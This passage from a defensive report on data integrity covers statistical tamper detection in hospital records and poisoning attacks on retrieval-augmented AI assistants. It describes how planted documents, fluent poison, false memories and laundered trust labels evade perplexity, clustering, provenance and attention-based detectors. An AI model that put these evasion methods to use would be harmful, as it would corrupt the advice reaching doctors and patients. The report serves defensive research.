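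Relations between measurements can limit the damage from an attack even when they cannot prevent it. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) studied Melbourne's pedestrian counters, which produce whole-number counts, as a ward does. It added the rule that people who walk into a junction must also leave it, and tested this against an attacker who knew the whole detector and optimised against it. With one counter compromised, the rule reduced the attacker's worst achievable distortion by 54%. The reduction was only 19% when a third of the counters were compromised.

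### Adding up small shifts over time

The residual test treats each night separately. Other tests look for small, persistent shifts, and these also work on a figure unrelated to any other, such as the switch count. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

Suppose that doctors switch an average of 16 patients a week away from drug B, with a standard deviation of 4. Each week the hospital works out d, the number of standard deviations by which the new count falls short of the average, and updates a running sum:

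new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + d − allowance)

An alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a limit. The allowance is usually half the shift that the hospital most wants to catch. A common choice is an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. With that allowance, if the next three counts are 12, 10 and 18, d is 1, 1.5 and −0.5, and the sum goes from 0 to 0.5, then 1.5, then back to 0.5. A second sum tracks counts above the average in the same way.

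*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, shows the benefit of a CUSUM on simulated readings whose average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. None of the eight readings after the rise falls outside the usual limits of three standard deviations for a single reading, but the CUSUM raises an alarm at the fifth.

Statisticians describe such a test by its average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. Tables from the software company SAS and JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* give the same values for the common setting. Applied to the switch counts, and on the assumption that these are independent and roughly normally distributed, they mean the following:

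| Patients removed from the count each week | Shift in standard deviations | Average weeks to a CUSUM alarm | Average weeks to an alarm from single readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 465 | 370 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.4 | 44 |

The CUSUM is better in every row, including the first, where a long wait means few false alarms. But if someone removes one patient a week, the CUSUM takes more than two and a half years on average to raise an alarm.

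The delay comes from the allowance of 0.5 subtracted each week. A shift of 1 standard deviation adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum in an average week, so the sum reaches 5 in about ten weeks. A shift of 0.5 adds nothing on average, so the sum reaches the limit only by chance. A shift of 0.25 lowers the sum by 0.25 in an average week, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero.

A smaller allowance detects the smallest shift somewhat sooner. With an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 8, the SAS tables give 84 weeks instead of 139, and a false alarm every 368 weeks instead of every 465. That is a good trade for one count, but a hospital that monitored 100 drug and ward combinations would have a false alarm about every four weeks.

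Tampering that grows slowly takes even longer to find. If the shift increases by 0.01 standard deviations a week, it takes nearly a year to reach the allowance of 0.5. A hospital that recalculates the average from recent months may never find it, because the altered counts become part of the average. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a collection of test data for water-quality sensors, includes errors that grow this way and describes them as particularly hard to detect without a long historical reference. A clean snapshot of old counts would provide one, but as it ages, comparisons with it will also pick up more genuine change.

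An attacker who knows the settings can keep the test statistic at or just below its limit, which control engineers call a zero-alarm attack. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) recommends using these attacks as a benchmark for the damage that a detector still permits. In the ward example, someone who can see and overwrite every count could remove 20 patients (the limit of 5 standard deviations) plus two more a week (the allowance). Over a year this comes to 124 of about 832 switches, or 15%, without an alarm. A monitor that normally gives an occasional false alarm would then give none, which is itself a clue. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) therefore also considers hidden attacks, which set off alarms at the normal rate.

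Slow tampering can do more harm than a sudden change if the system's output is fed back into it as input. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026) simulated the administrative AI of a primary care practice with 1,000 synthetic patients. A single change of 10% without feedback produced a total error of 0.39, close to the 0.31 produced by accidental drift. A change of 1%, repeated over 100 feedback cycles, produced 2.94. An error that large should stand out against a fixed reference from before the tampering, but each step towards it is small.

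### Why drift tests cannot identify tampering

Two-sample tests check whether a recent batch of figures differs from a reference batch by more than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose the hospital gave at most 140 doses of drug B on 60% of the reference days but on only 40% of recent days, and this gap of 0.20 is the largest. At the 5% level, the test would detect a change with 100 days in each batch, where the threshold is about 0.19, but not with 30 days in each, where it is about 0.35.

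Such tests usually examine one column of figures at a time, so they can miss changes in how the columns relate. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the inputs, from real drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and notes that detecting real drift typically requires outcome data. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), researchers gradually weakened the link between two variables while keeping the distribution of the inputs the same. Two standard monitors missed the change. One was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and the other raised a few alerts that were unrelated to the size of the change.

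In the hospital, a tamperer could use this gap by moving drug B's recorded switches from patients with weak kidneys to patients with healthy ones. The total number of switches and the number of patients in each group would stay the same, but B would look better for the patients the doctor asked about.

More recent detectors can identify the type of change. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) describes a monitor that distinguishes real from virtual drift. In 40 test runs it raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the right type, though with so few runs the true error rate could be as high as 9%. But knowing the type of change does not establish its cause, because a resistant strain and an edited record can both alter the relation between a drug and the number of switches. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues make the same point about their counters, where a crowd surge and a replayed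 recording both look abnormal but only the recording is an attack.

Two studies from 2026 looked at whether alarms can distinguish tampering from ordinary change. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned the data of classifiers for networks of connected devices and checked whether a drift detector's alarms fell on the poisoned samples. None did when the poisoning flipped labels, and 1 of 24 did in one of the tests with added noise. The criterion is strict, since an alarm may come some time after its cause, but the results suggest that investigators who start from a drift alarm will often look in the wrong part of the data.

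*USAD* (2026) reports a much better result for images. It tested two statistics on batches of images that attackers had altered to mislead a classifier, and on batches from a slightly different but honest source. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest batches, the statistics flagged 99.6% and 99.9% of the altered ones. However, the altered images had shifted further from the reference than the honest ones had, so the method was separating large shifts from small ones. The seller of B has a strong incentive to keep the shift small.

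The usual response to drift can even help the attacker. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review of monitoring in electricity grids, recommends that the model give priority to new data when they conflict with old assumptions. This is sensible when customers' demand for power has changed, but if someone has tampered with the data, the update teaches the model to treat the tampering as normal. A hospital can avoid this by having a person find the reason for a shift before anyone accepts the new baseline.

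### A measurement the attacker cannot reach

One remedy is to include measurements that the attacker can't write to. A change a = Hc passes because the attacker can alter every measurement that c affects. If c also affects a measurement the attacker can't alter, the figures will disagree.

Suppose that nurses on ward A scan a barcode at the bedside for each dose, and that the scans go to a separate database to which neither the supplier of the dispensing cabinets nor the feed's administrators can write. The scans show 100 doses, again with an error of 2. The attacker raises ward A's report and the pharmacy total by 20, as before. The residual test now has four measurements:

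| Measurement | Value | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A's report | 120 | 112 | 8 |
| Ward B's report | 50 | 54 | −4 |
| Pharmacy total | 170 | 166 | 4 |
| Ward A's bedside scans | 100 | 112 | −12 |

The squared residuals add up to 240, and dividing by the error variance of 4 gives 60. With two degrees of freedom, the 5% threshold is 5.99, so the change that previously scored 0 now triggers a clear alarm.

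The scans protect only ward A. If the attacker instead raises both ward B's report and the total by 20, all four figures agree and the sum is 0 again. To rule out every such change, the protected measurements alone must determine all the unknowns. Here that takes two protected measurements, such as the scans and a secure pharmacy total.

The number of measurements that need protection grows with the number of unknowns. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2018) calculates it for a grid with 14 buses and 17 meters. The operator would have to protect 13 meters, the same as the number of unknowns, to stop every undetectable change. Protecting 3 would be enough against an attacker who can alter at most two meters. A hospital with a limited budget could similarly start by protecting the figures that most affect the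 ranking.

A second record also helps with drift. If ward A really uses more of drug B in winter, its report and its scans will rise together, so the difference between them will stay near zero. The hospital can run a CUSUM on this difference, which has a standard deviation of about 2.8 doses. A false increase of three doses a night would usually pass the residual test, but it is a shift of about one standard deviation, so the CUSUM would catch it in about ten nights on average. A broken scanner would cause the same alarm, so someone still has to find out which record is wrong and why.

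For the switch count, the second record could come from the prescribing system, where each switch leaves an order to stop drug B and an order to start another drug. If the orders show 16 switches in a week and the feed reports 12, the hospital has a discrepancy to investigate. The comparison is of little use if the same software produces both numbers or the same contractor can edit both.

When steered advice changes the doses that doctors give, two accurate records will still agree, because both show the doses actually given. To detect the effect of the advice, the hospital has to track the aid's recommendations as well as its inputs.

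## Screening documents by content and by origin

No equation constrains documents the way one ties the ward reports to the pharmacy total, so a document filter has to look for other signs, either in the text or in the record of where it came from. A hospital can run the filter at ingestion, when a document enters the corpus, or at retrieval, when a doctor's question brings the document up.

### Perplexity

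A standard content filter measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The filter flags documents whose perplexity is above a limit, often set so that 99% of clean documents fall below it.

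Perplexity filtering works against text that a program has assembled to match a question's embedding by swapping word fragments without regard for grammar. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, produced such text and measured a median perplexity of about 32,000, against 41 for ordinary documents. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate caught all of it. When they wrote the attack as normal sentences instead, the median fell to 33 and the filter caught none.

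Fluent poison passes perplexity filters because a language model builds text mostly from words to which it gives a high probability, and a second model trained on similar material tends to give those words a high probability too. Machine-written poison therefore tends to have low perplexity, while the perplexity of human writing varies more. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), clean passages from the NQ collection had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while poisoned passages clustered around 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1.

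The filter can even rank poisoned text as safer than clean text. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, cite AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.12 for PoisonedRAG texts, far below chance. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, report a higher AUROC of 0.77 on NQ, but a threshold at the 99th percentile of clean text still missed every poisoned passage. The same filter missed only 6% of the passages they generated themselves from the same template for a medical corpus. A filter that detects one researcher's poisoned passages may therefore miss another's.

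*Beyond Explicit Refusals* warns that reversing the test to flag unusually smooth text would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. In a hospital, these would probably include carefully edited guidelines and any notice that staff drafted with a language model.

Several refinements look for awkward wording in parts of a document. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) computes perplexity chunk by chunk, because an average over the whole document can hide one strange passage. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) masks selected words and flags documents in which the masked words were abnormally hard to predict. Both methods have little to detect in a document that is fluent throughout. Asking a language model to judge the text may not help either. In *MIRAGE* (2025), poisoned documents written in the style of the surrounding corpus had the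 same perplexity as clean ones, and GPT-4o mini classified them as safe.

### Outliers, clusters and copied questions

Another filter flags documents whose embeddings lie far from the corpus average. *Semantic Chameleon* tested it on two corpora using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned documents caught and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The filter scored 0.18 on Wikipedia articles and 0.014 on posts from a computer security forum. A filter for rare keywords dropped from 0.40 to 0.01. The planted documents were about bypassing security controls, so their vocabulary was unusual in an encyclopedia but routine on the forum. A page that promotes B would be similarly hard to spot in a collection full of antibiotic guidance.

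Clustering filters group retrieved passages with similar embeddings, but their designers disagree about which group to remove. Bin Munir and colleagues retrieve 50 passages, form three clusters and keep the largest, assuming that most of the passages are clean. Some of the other filters that Kumar and Sahaym tested remove the passages closest together, on the assumption that texts written for one attack resemble each other. Keeping the largest group fails if the attacker has planted most of the passages. Removing the tightest group may discard three legitimate guidelines on the same infection, and if the attacker plants only one document, as in CorruptRAG, there is no cluster of planted texts to find.

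Each PoisonedRAG text contains a copy of the question, which is easier for a filter to detect. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* flags passages that are unusually similar to the question. Bin Munir and colleagues compare the question with the first 20 words of each passage and discard the passage if the overlap is above 0.8. They also found that a passage keeps almost the same rank in the search results if the attacker paraphrases the question.

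Mohanty and colleagues showed that a defence can fail when that sign is missing. Their system combined an ingestion filter with two later checks, and it cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 79% to 1%. They then left out the copied question and gave each planted document a plausible title, without changing the false claim. All 500 documents tested passed the ingestion filter. On NQ, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% when the system had no defences.

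A small edit to an existing document is even harder to detect from embeddings. Mohanty and colleagues describe tests by another group, the developers of RAGShield, in which an insider changes a number in an official text, such as a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new versions was above 0.999. Changing a digit in a dosing table would probably move the table's embedding just as little.

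### Copies and contradictions

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice changing a single character produces a different code. Comparing hashes quickly finds exact copies, but it removed none of the PoisonedRAG texts because a language model had worded each one separately. Near-duplicate filters compare embeddings instead, so they can also catch documents that say much the same thing in different words.

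Contradiction filters usually rely on a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested links every pair of passages that contradict each other and keeps the largest set of passages with no links between them. These comparisons took about 7 seconds per question on a desktop processor, while a duplicate check took less than a millisecond. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) also compares the two halves of each document and limits how much one poisoned document can raise suspicion of its clean neighbours.

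A contradiction shows that two passages disagree, but not which of them is wrong. If the assistant retrieves one guideline that recommends A and four planted pages that recommend B, the planted pages form the largest consistent set. A genuine safety notice also contradicts the advice it replaces. Bin Munir and colleagues instead compare passages with the answer the language model gives without any documents. They discard a passage that strongly contradicts this answer unless it shows evidence of a legitimate update. Some exception of this kind is necessary, but CorruptRAG's texts are written to look like updates. A page that only praises B may not contradict anything.

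Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested how well content screening catches plain falsehoods, using Aegis, an open-source memory store that Karunanidhi's own company builds for AI assistants. Its full screening pipeline caught 83% of the malicious instructions in a test set of tool outputs and flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious-looking words. Karunanidhi then added 360 false memories written as ordinary conversation. In one, an assistant tells a user who has 20 Spotify playlists that they have 15.

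The screening rejected none of the 360. They made up 1.2% of the memory, yet the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. Nothing in the sentence about playlists reveals the true number, so a better classifier of the same type would probably fail too. A filter would need information from outside the text to catch the error.

### Ten ordinary documents

A filter at ingestion can keep a bad document out before any doctor's question retrieves it. Pathak and Sharma designed one such filter and then tried to defeat it. The filter looks for hubs, which are documents that a search returns for many unrelated questions. It counts how many of 5,570 sample questions, called sentinels, would retrieve each new document. It rejects documents with counts above a threshold, which is set to reject 1% of ordinary documents.

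Their attack plants ten documents around one target question. Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to that question, although about 0.68 is enough to enter the top ten. Few sentinels lie close enough to retrieve these documents, so none of the documents looks like a hub. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, planting three, five or ten documents took the same number of places in the top ten. In a working search index, which trades some accuracy for speed, the ten documents still took an average of 9.9 places.

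The researchers first ran this test with points placed directly in the embedding space, then repeated it with real text. They wrote fluent documents that combined the question's terms with a planted claim. All ten documents passed the filter and filled all ten places. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, then repeated the planted claim in its answers to 88% of the target questions, compared with 0% without the documents.

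The claim presented an invented code as the correct answer, which made successes easy to count. Using an invented code probably also made the attack easier than promoting B would be, because nothing in the model's training or the retrieved passages contradicted it.

Since each document looks ordinary alone, Pathak and Sharma next examined documents that arrive together. A near-duplicate test measured how similar each new document was to the others in its batch. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught every attack that used tightly clustered documents. An attacker can respond by spreading the documents out while keeping them close enough to the question to rank in the top ten. Another test counted how often documents in a batch matched the same sentinels. With all the tests running, the best spread still won the attacker an average of 4.5 of the top ten places.

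The remainder stayed about the same at every false-positive rate up to 10%, and disappeared only when the threshold was strict enough to flag every honest batch on a single topic. On a second corpus, drawn from the general web, the attacker kept 7.8 places. Detection can also fail in large databases, which often divide their documents among several servers. If each server checks only its own arrivals, an attacker can send one document to each and leave no batch to detect.

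Finally, the researchers trained a classifier on thousands of attack batches and honest batches. It used every measure they could compute from the embeddings and sentinels. Its performance depended entirely on the honest batches in the comparison:

| Honest batches | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Documents at their natural locations, including niche topics | 1.00 |
| Honest documents at the same kind of location as the attack | 0.46 |

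Pathak and Sharma then set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on a mixed stream of honest uploads that included batches of the type in the second row. The classifier caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the honest batches at attack-like locations, so it barely distinguished them.

Those honest batches were partly artificial. The researchers took real documents on one topic and moved their embeddings to areas that few sentinels cover, to imitate someone uploading material on a neglected subject. The 4.2% therefore applies to a corpus that receives such uploads, as a hospital's might when it adds its first documents on a rare infection. Judging by the first row, the classifier would probably do much better if all the new documents fell in well-covered areas.

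### What the impossibility argument proves

Pathak and Sharma argue that no cleverer test of the same information would succeed. The argument has five steps:

1. The detector decides using only the embeddings of the documents that arrive together and the sentinels.
2. Attack batches and honest batches of the same size each follow some probability distribution over possible embeddings.
3. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. An alarm is one such event, so the share of attacks caught cannot exceed the false-positive rate by more than this distance.
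4. The attacker chooses how widely to spread the documents, and can pick the spread that makes the distance smallest.
5. The smallest distance is close to zero.

For example, if the distance is 0.03, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 4% of the attacks. If the distance is 0.60, the detector might catch up to 61%.

The third step is a standard result in statistics and holds for any detector that fits the first step, however sophisticated. The conclusion therefore depends on the fifth step, which rests on experiments. If the classifier had separated the two distributions, that would have proved that they differ by at least a certain amount. Its failure doesn't prove that they are the same, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

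A geometric argument also supports the fifth step. Rotating an honest batch as a whole until it surrounds the target question preserves the angles between its documents, so any test of the batch's internal shape gives the same result. Only the batch's location changes, and an honest upload on a neglected topic could have that location too. This makes the step plausible for corpora that receive such uploads, but does not prove it for every corpus.

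The limit doesn't apply to detectors that use other information. Perplexity filters and contradiction checks work on the wording, which the first step of the proof excludes. Pathak and Sharma's fluent documents got past a perplexity filter, but that is a separate experimental finding. The proof also wouldn't cover checks at ingestion that compare a document's claims with official figures, or that look at who supplied the document or which questions retrieve it. The paper's claim that no ingestion-time filter can contain the attack is therefore broader than its proof.

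### Looking at who asks

A new document on a useful subject should soon match different questions from different people, while documents planted to target one question may match only that question. Pathak and Sharma call this signal "demand", and it is available only once people use the system.

The detector computes the share of a question's top results that entered the corpus recently, and counts how many distinct questions retrieve the same group of new documents. It raises an alarm when the share is high and the count is low. Suppose ten new pages on antibiotics for patients with weak kidneys fill the top results for a doctor's question. If no other question retrieves them, the detector flags them and someone should review them. They look like a genuine update if forty other questions about kidney patients also retrieve them.

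The researchers attacked 300 questions and added 300 honest uploads on new topics. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught all 300 attacks. It flagged none of the 714 ordinary questions that had retrieved honest new documents. The detection result suggests a true miss rate of at most about 1%, but only for attacks like these, which were not designed to evade the detector.

Pathak and Sharma list four ways in which an attacker might respond:

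- target a popular question and accept fewer of the top places;
- spread the documents over several questions that people really ask;
- add the documents slowly, so that the early ones no longer count as recent;
- send artificial questions to create the appearance of demand.

They tested none of these. The seller of B may evade the detector without trying, because doctors ask many different questions about urinary infections. A legitimate page on a rare disease could look suspicious because almost nobody needs it. The detector also needs data from some retrievals to estimate demand, so it may raise the alarm only after a few doctors have received steered answers.

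*Semantic Chameleon* tested a related measure and got more modest results. The measure divides the number of times a document is retrieved for sensitive questions by its total retrievals. A document retrieved 18 times for sensitive questions and twice for ordinary ones would score 0.9. The method's F1 score was 0.63 on the Wikipedia corpus and 0.17 on the security forum, the highest of the four methods compared on each. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it caught 67% of the attacks in the Wikipedia corpus but only 17% in the forum. It also requires someone to decide in advance which questions are sensitive, and in a hospital almost any question about treatment could qualify.

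### Manifests and signatures

The simplest provenance check uses a manifest, a list of approved documents with the hash of each. If someone changes one digit in a document's dosing table, the hash no longer matches, even though its embedding barely changes. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key issued exactly that text.

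*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a manifest on an assistant for UK building regulations. The assistant used LightRAG, an open-source system that stores passages of the original documents. LightRAG also has a language model extract entities (such as an escape stair), the relations between them, and a short description of each, which it stores too. When someone asks a question, the system gives the answering model both passages and descriptions.

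The filter gave a passage a trust score of 2 if its document was in the manifest with a matching hash, and −1 if the document could not be traced to the manifest. It combined this score with similarity to the question and a test for outliers. The experiment used 72 poisoned questions and 78 clean ones, each asked three times:

| | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned questions that got the attacker's value | 15.7% | 2.3% |
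| Poisoned questions answered correctly | 42.1% | 85.7% |
| Clean questions answered correctly | 89.7% | 92.3% |

The manifest kept all planted passages from reaching the answering model. In one run with all the defences on, the search found about 55 planted passages per question, and none got through. The manifest did little harm on clean questions, partly because it listed every honest document in the experiment. The outlier test was less safe, and one version cut accuracy on clean questions by 32 percentage points.

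In the few attacks that still succeeded, the answers cited no planted passage. He's thesis traces these attacks to descriptions that LightRAG had extracted from the planted documents during indexing, before the filter ran. For two of these questions, the full text sent to the answering model always contained the planted claim, but only in the descriptions. LightRAG merges information from several documents into one description and doesn't record which document supplied which part, so the filter couldn't check the descriptions against the manifest.

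A genuine amendment to the fire safety rules took the same route. He wrote 20 questions that depended on it and ran them under three conditions:

| Amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the corpus | 3 of 20 |
| In the corpus but not in the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| In the corpus and in the manifest | 16 of 20 |

Leaving the amendment out of the manifest seemed harmless only because its content leaked through the descriptions, as the poison had. If the hospital closed that leak, the filter would block any unlisted amendment, genuine or planted, because a new document has no entry in the manifest until someone approves it.

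The confusion matters because fake amendments are persuasive. He planted fake 2026 amendment notices for three rules. One notice raised the minimum width of an escape stair from 800 to 900 mm. All 18 answers gave the invented value as the replacement for the old one. He recommends checking all documents, including official amendments, through a logged process before indexing them. In the hospital, that would mean approving a page before the assistant summarises it or saves notes from it.

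Checking documents before they become searchable takes time, and new information may be urgent. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, tested a compromise in which a new document becomes searchable at once but disappears at a deadline unless it has passed a check. When the checks fell behind, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. Checking everything first prevented this exposure, but clean documents took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of 3 milliseconds. A pharmacist's review would take hours or days, so the hospital would face a much larger trade-off, for instance when a drug recall arrives at night.

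Their system also records the source, version and upload batch of each stored item. If a contractor's account is compromised, the hospital could use such records to withdraw everything that came through it. A broad withdrawal also removes legitimate documents, but withdrawing fewer may leave related poisoned ones in place.

### Trust as a ranking factor

A hospital may not want to exclude every unapproved source. It could instead rank documents by trust as well as similarity, so that an approved guideline beats an equally relevant web page. Karunanidhi tested this approach in Aegis, which labels each memory by the channel through which it arrived. The user's own conversations count as internal, while web pages and tool outputs count as untrusted. The main part of the ranking score is:

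score = similarity weight × similarity + trust weight × trust

Internal memories have a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted ones 0. Aegis's default weights were 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, so an internal memory gained 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points. An untrusted memory could overcome this with a similarity advantage of more than 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories, which reused the wording of the questions, had an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, so the default trust weight was too small to offset it.

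Karunanidhi raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. The advantage needed rose to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544, more than the false memories had. The table shows the share of 120 questions answered correctly:

| Contents of the memory | No trust weight | Weight 0.15 | Weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories are the only untrusted content | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
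| Harmless untrusted memories as well as false ones | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the answers are in untrusted ones | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The 70% in the second row overstates how well the defence works, because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so pushing them down the ranking also removed distractions. In the third row, the genuine evidence came through untrusted channels, and the stronger weight kept all of it out of the results. With that weight, an internal memory with a similarity of 0.46 outranked an untrusted memory that matched the question perfectly. The information was lost, although the assistant usually declined to answer rather than invent something.

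The third row is an extreme case, since real systems will rarely receive all their evidence through untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the loss to grow in proportion to the share of untrusted evidence, so if that share is 10%, about 10% of answerable questions fail. In the hospital, the first report of a side effect might come from an outside website that the assistant does not yet trust.

Karunanidhi concludes that no single trust weight works well in this formula and proposes a quota limiting the share of retrieved material that may come from untrusted sources. Nobody has tested the quota in Aegis, and it would have to be low. Without a defence, false memories made up only 20% of the retrieved material, which a 20% quota would have allowed, and accuracy still fell to 30%.

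Trust labels can also be wrong. Karunanidhi cites Yedidel Louck's argument that an attacker can make an untrusted statement look trustworthy by getting the assistant to summarise it, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or creating false corroboration. For example, if the assistant saves its summary of a supplier's web page as an internal note, the note has a more trusted label than the page. Louck's remedy is to label each statement with its original source when the system first stores it, and to keep that label through later copies and summaries.

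### What origin cannot settle

An accurate record of origin does not show that a statement is true. An infectious-disease society may publish a mistake, and a respected journal may print a study that the maker of drug B designed to favour it. Kumar and Sahaym explicitly exclude "the veracity of a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance" from their study.

An insider with the right to sign documents can exploit the same gap by signing a false one, because the signature will be valid. Xu, Zhou and colleagues cite RAGShield's finding that a system relying on provenance alone did no better against such an insider than one with no defence. Their own design therefore requires a document to pass both a content check and a source check.

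The content check then needs a reliable reference for comparison. RAGShield extracts numerical claims, compares them with a registry drawn from several sources, and checks whether a change falls within a period when official updates are due. This could catch a changed dose limit if the registry covers that drug and the attacker has not also altered the registry's sources.

He tried a similar idea with a table of 145 official values, which covered about half of the test questions, but it made no measurable difference. The planted text made false claims about where a rule applied, without contradicting the official numbers. The seller of B could likewise leave every dose in the guideline correct and add that B is the usual choice for patients with weak kidneys.

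## Checks made while the answer is being generated

A poisoned page that passes the content and provenance checks reaches the language model alongside the legitimate passages. The hospital can still check how the model uses them by measuring which passages it draws on, removing some to see whether the answer changes, asking for a separate answer from each passage, or having a second model review the evidence.

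### Where the model's attention goes

As a language model writes each token of its answer, it gives every token it has already read a weight, called attention, and draws more on the tokens with larger weights. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that planted documents attract a disproportionate share of this attention. They also found that planted text makes the model more confident, so a detector that waits for signs of doubt would miss it. Their own detector, D-SCAN, measures how evenly the attention is spread:

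1. For each retrieved document, add up the attention that its tokens receive while the model writes the answer, and divide by the document's length.
2. Divide each result by the total for all the documents, which gives shares w₁ to w₅ that add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy, −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + w₅ ln w₅). It is highest when all the shares are equal.

With invented shares for five documents, the entropy comes out as follows:

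| Situation | Attention shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest documents, all useful | 0.20 each | 1.61 |
| One planted document among four honest ones | 0.60, then 0.10 each | 1.23 |
| Two planted documents among three honest ones | 0.35 each, then 0.10 each | 1.43 |
| Five planted documents | 0.20 each | 1.61 |

D-SCAN checks for the drop in entropy shown in the second and third rows. The second row could also describe a clean search in which one guideline answers the doctor's question and the other four documents barely matter. In the last row, the attacker has supplied all five documents, and the entropy is back to its clean value.

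The full detector feeds entropy and several related measures, for documents and for single tokens, into a linear classifier. Ren and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Each question appeared once with five clean documents and once with two of the five replaced by PoisonedRAG texts. With ten generated answers per question, the AUROC was 0.93 on 2Wiki, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on MuSiQue. With a single answer, it fell to 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88. The detector also worked when the planted texts had failed to change the answer, so it could find some of them before they do harm. The choice of questions probably helped, because answering them from clean documents already spreads the model's attention across several documents.

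A more serious objection comes from Kumar and Sahaym, who found that the clean documents in this experiment were all cut to 100 words, while the planted ones ran from 119 to 162. Counting words, without a language model, separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999, which is higher than D-SCAN's AUROC on the same documents.

D-SCAN may still have been detecting more than length. Its document measure divides by length, so a longer document doesn't automatically get a higher share. Length is more likely to affect the measures for single tokens, which can change just because there are more tokens, and these measures contributed much of D-SCAN's performance. When Ren and colleagues removed the document measures and kept only the token ones, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.86. The experiment needs to be repeated with documents of equal length to determine how much of the signal comes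 from poisoning.

Attention is also a weaker signal when several planted texts agree, because the attention is split among them. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the attention that any one influential token can receive. If m tokens look identical to the model, each can receive at most 1/m of the attention. In the paper's experiment on HotpotQA, the largest attention weight fell steadily as the number of PoisonedRAG texts grew. The paper's remedy is to run the model on random subsets of the passages and average the results, because a small subset is less likely to contain several planted texts.

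Other detectors use the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. RevPRAG looks for activation patterns typical of poisoned answers. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, it reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.75. Of two detectors designed to detect hallucinations, HaloScope reached 0.66 to 0.81 and ReDeEP reached 0.77 to 0.84. These figures come from the same documents of unequal length, so they are a weak basis for ranking the methods.

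*RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for a consensus among the activations that the retrieved documents produce in the model. It held the success rate of attacks using planted instructions or text built by adversarial decoding to 11% or less across three models and three datasets. The consensus is useful only if honest documents form it, and the same condition is the main limit on voting.

### Removing a passage to see what changes

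Attention shows where the model looked, which is not quite the same as what changed its answer. A more direct test removes a passage and measures the effect:

influence of a passage = probability of the answer with all passages − probability of the answer without that passage

This is the leave-one-out score. It works well if a single planted page is responsible for the recommendation of B. Suppose, however, that the attacker has planted two pages, and that either is enough to persuade the model:

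| Planted pages in the input | Probability that the model recommends B |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Only the first | 0.95 |
| Only the second | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing either page alone leaves the probability at 0.95, because the other page is still there. Each page therefore gets a score of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, although together they raised the probability by 0.90.

In real attacks, a single planted text is often enough to produce the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions from NQ, with five planted texts per question. The attacker's answer appeared for 92 questions, and for 91 of those, at least one planted text could produce it alone.

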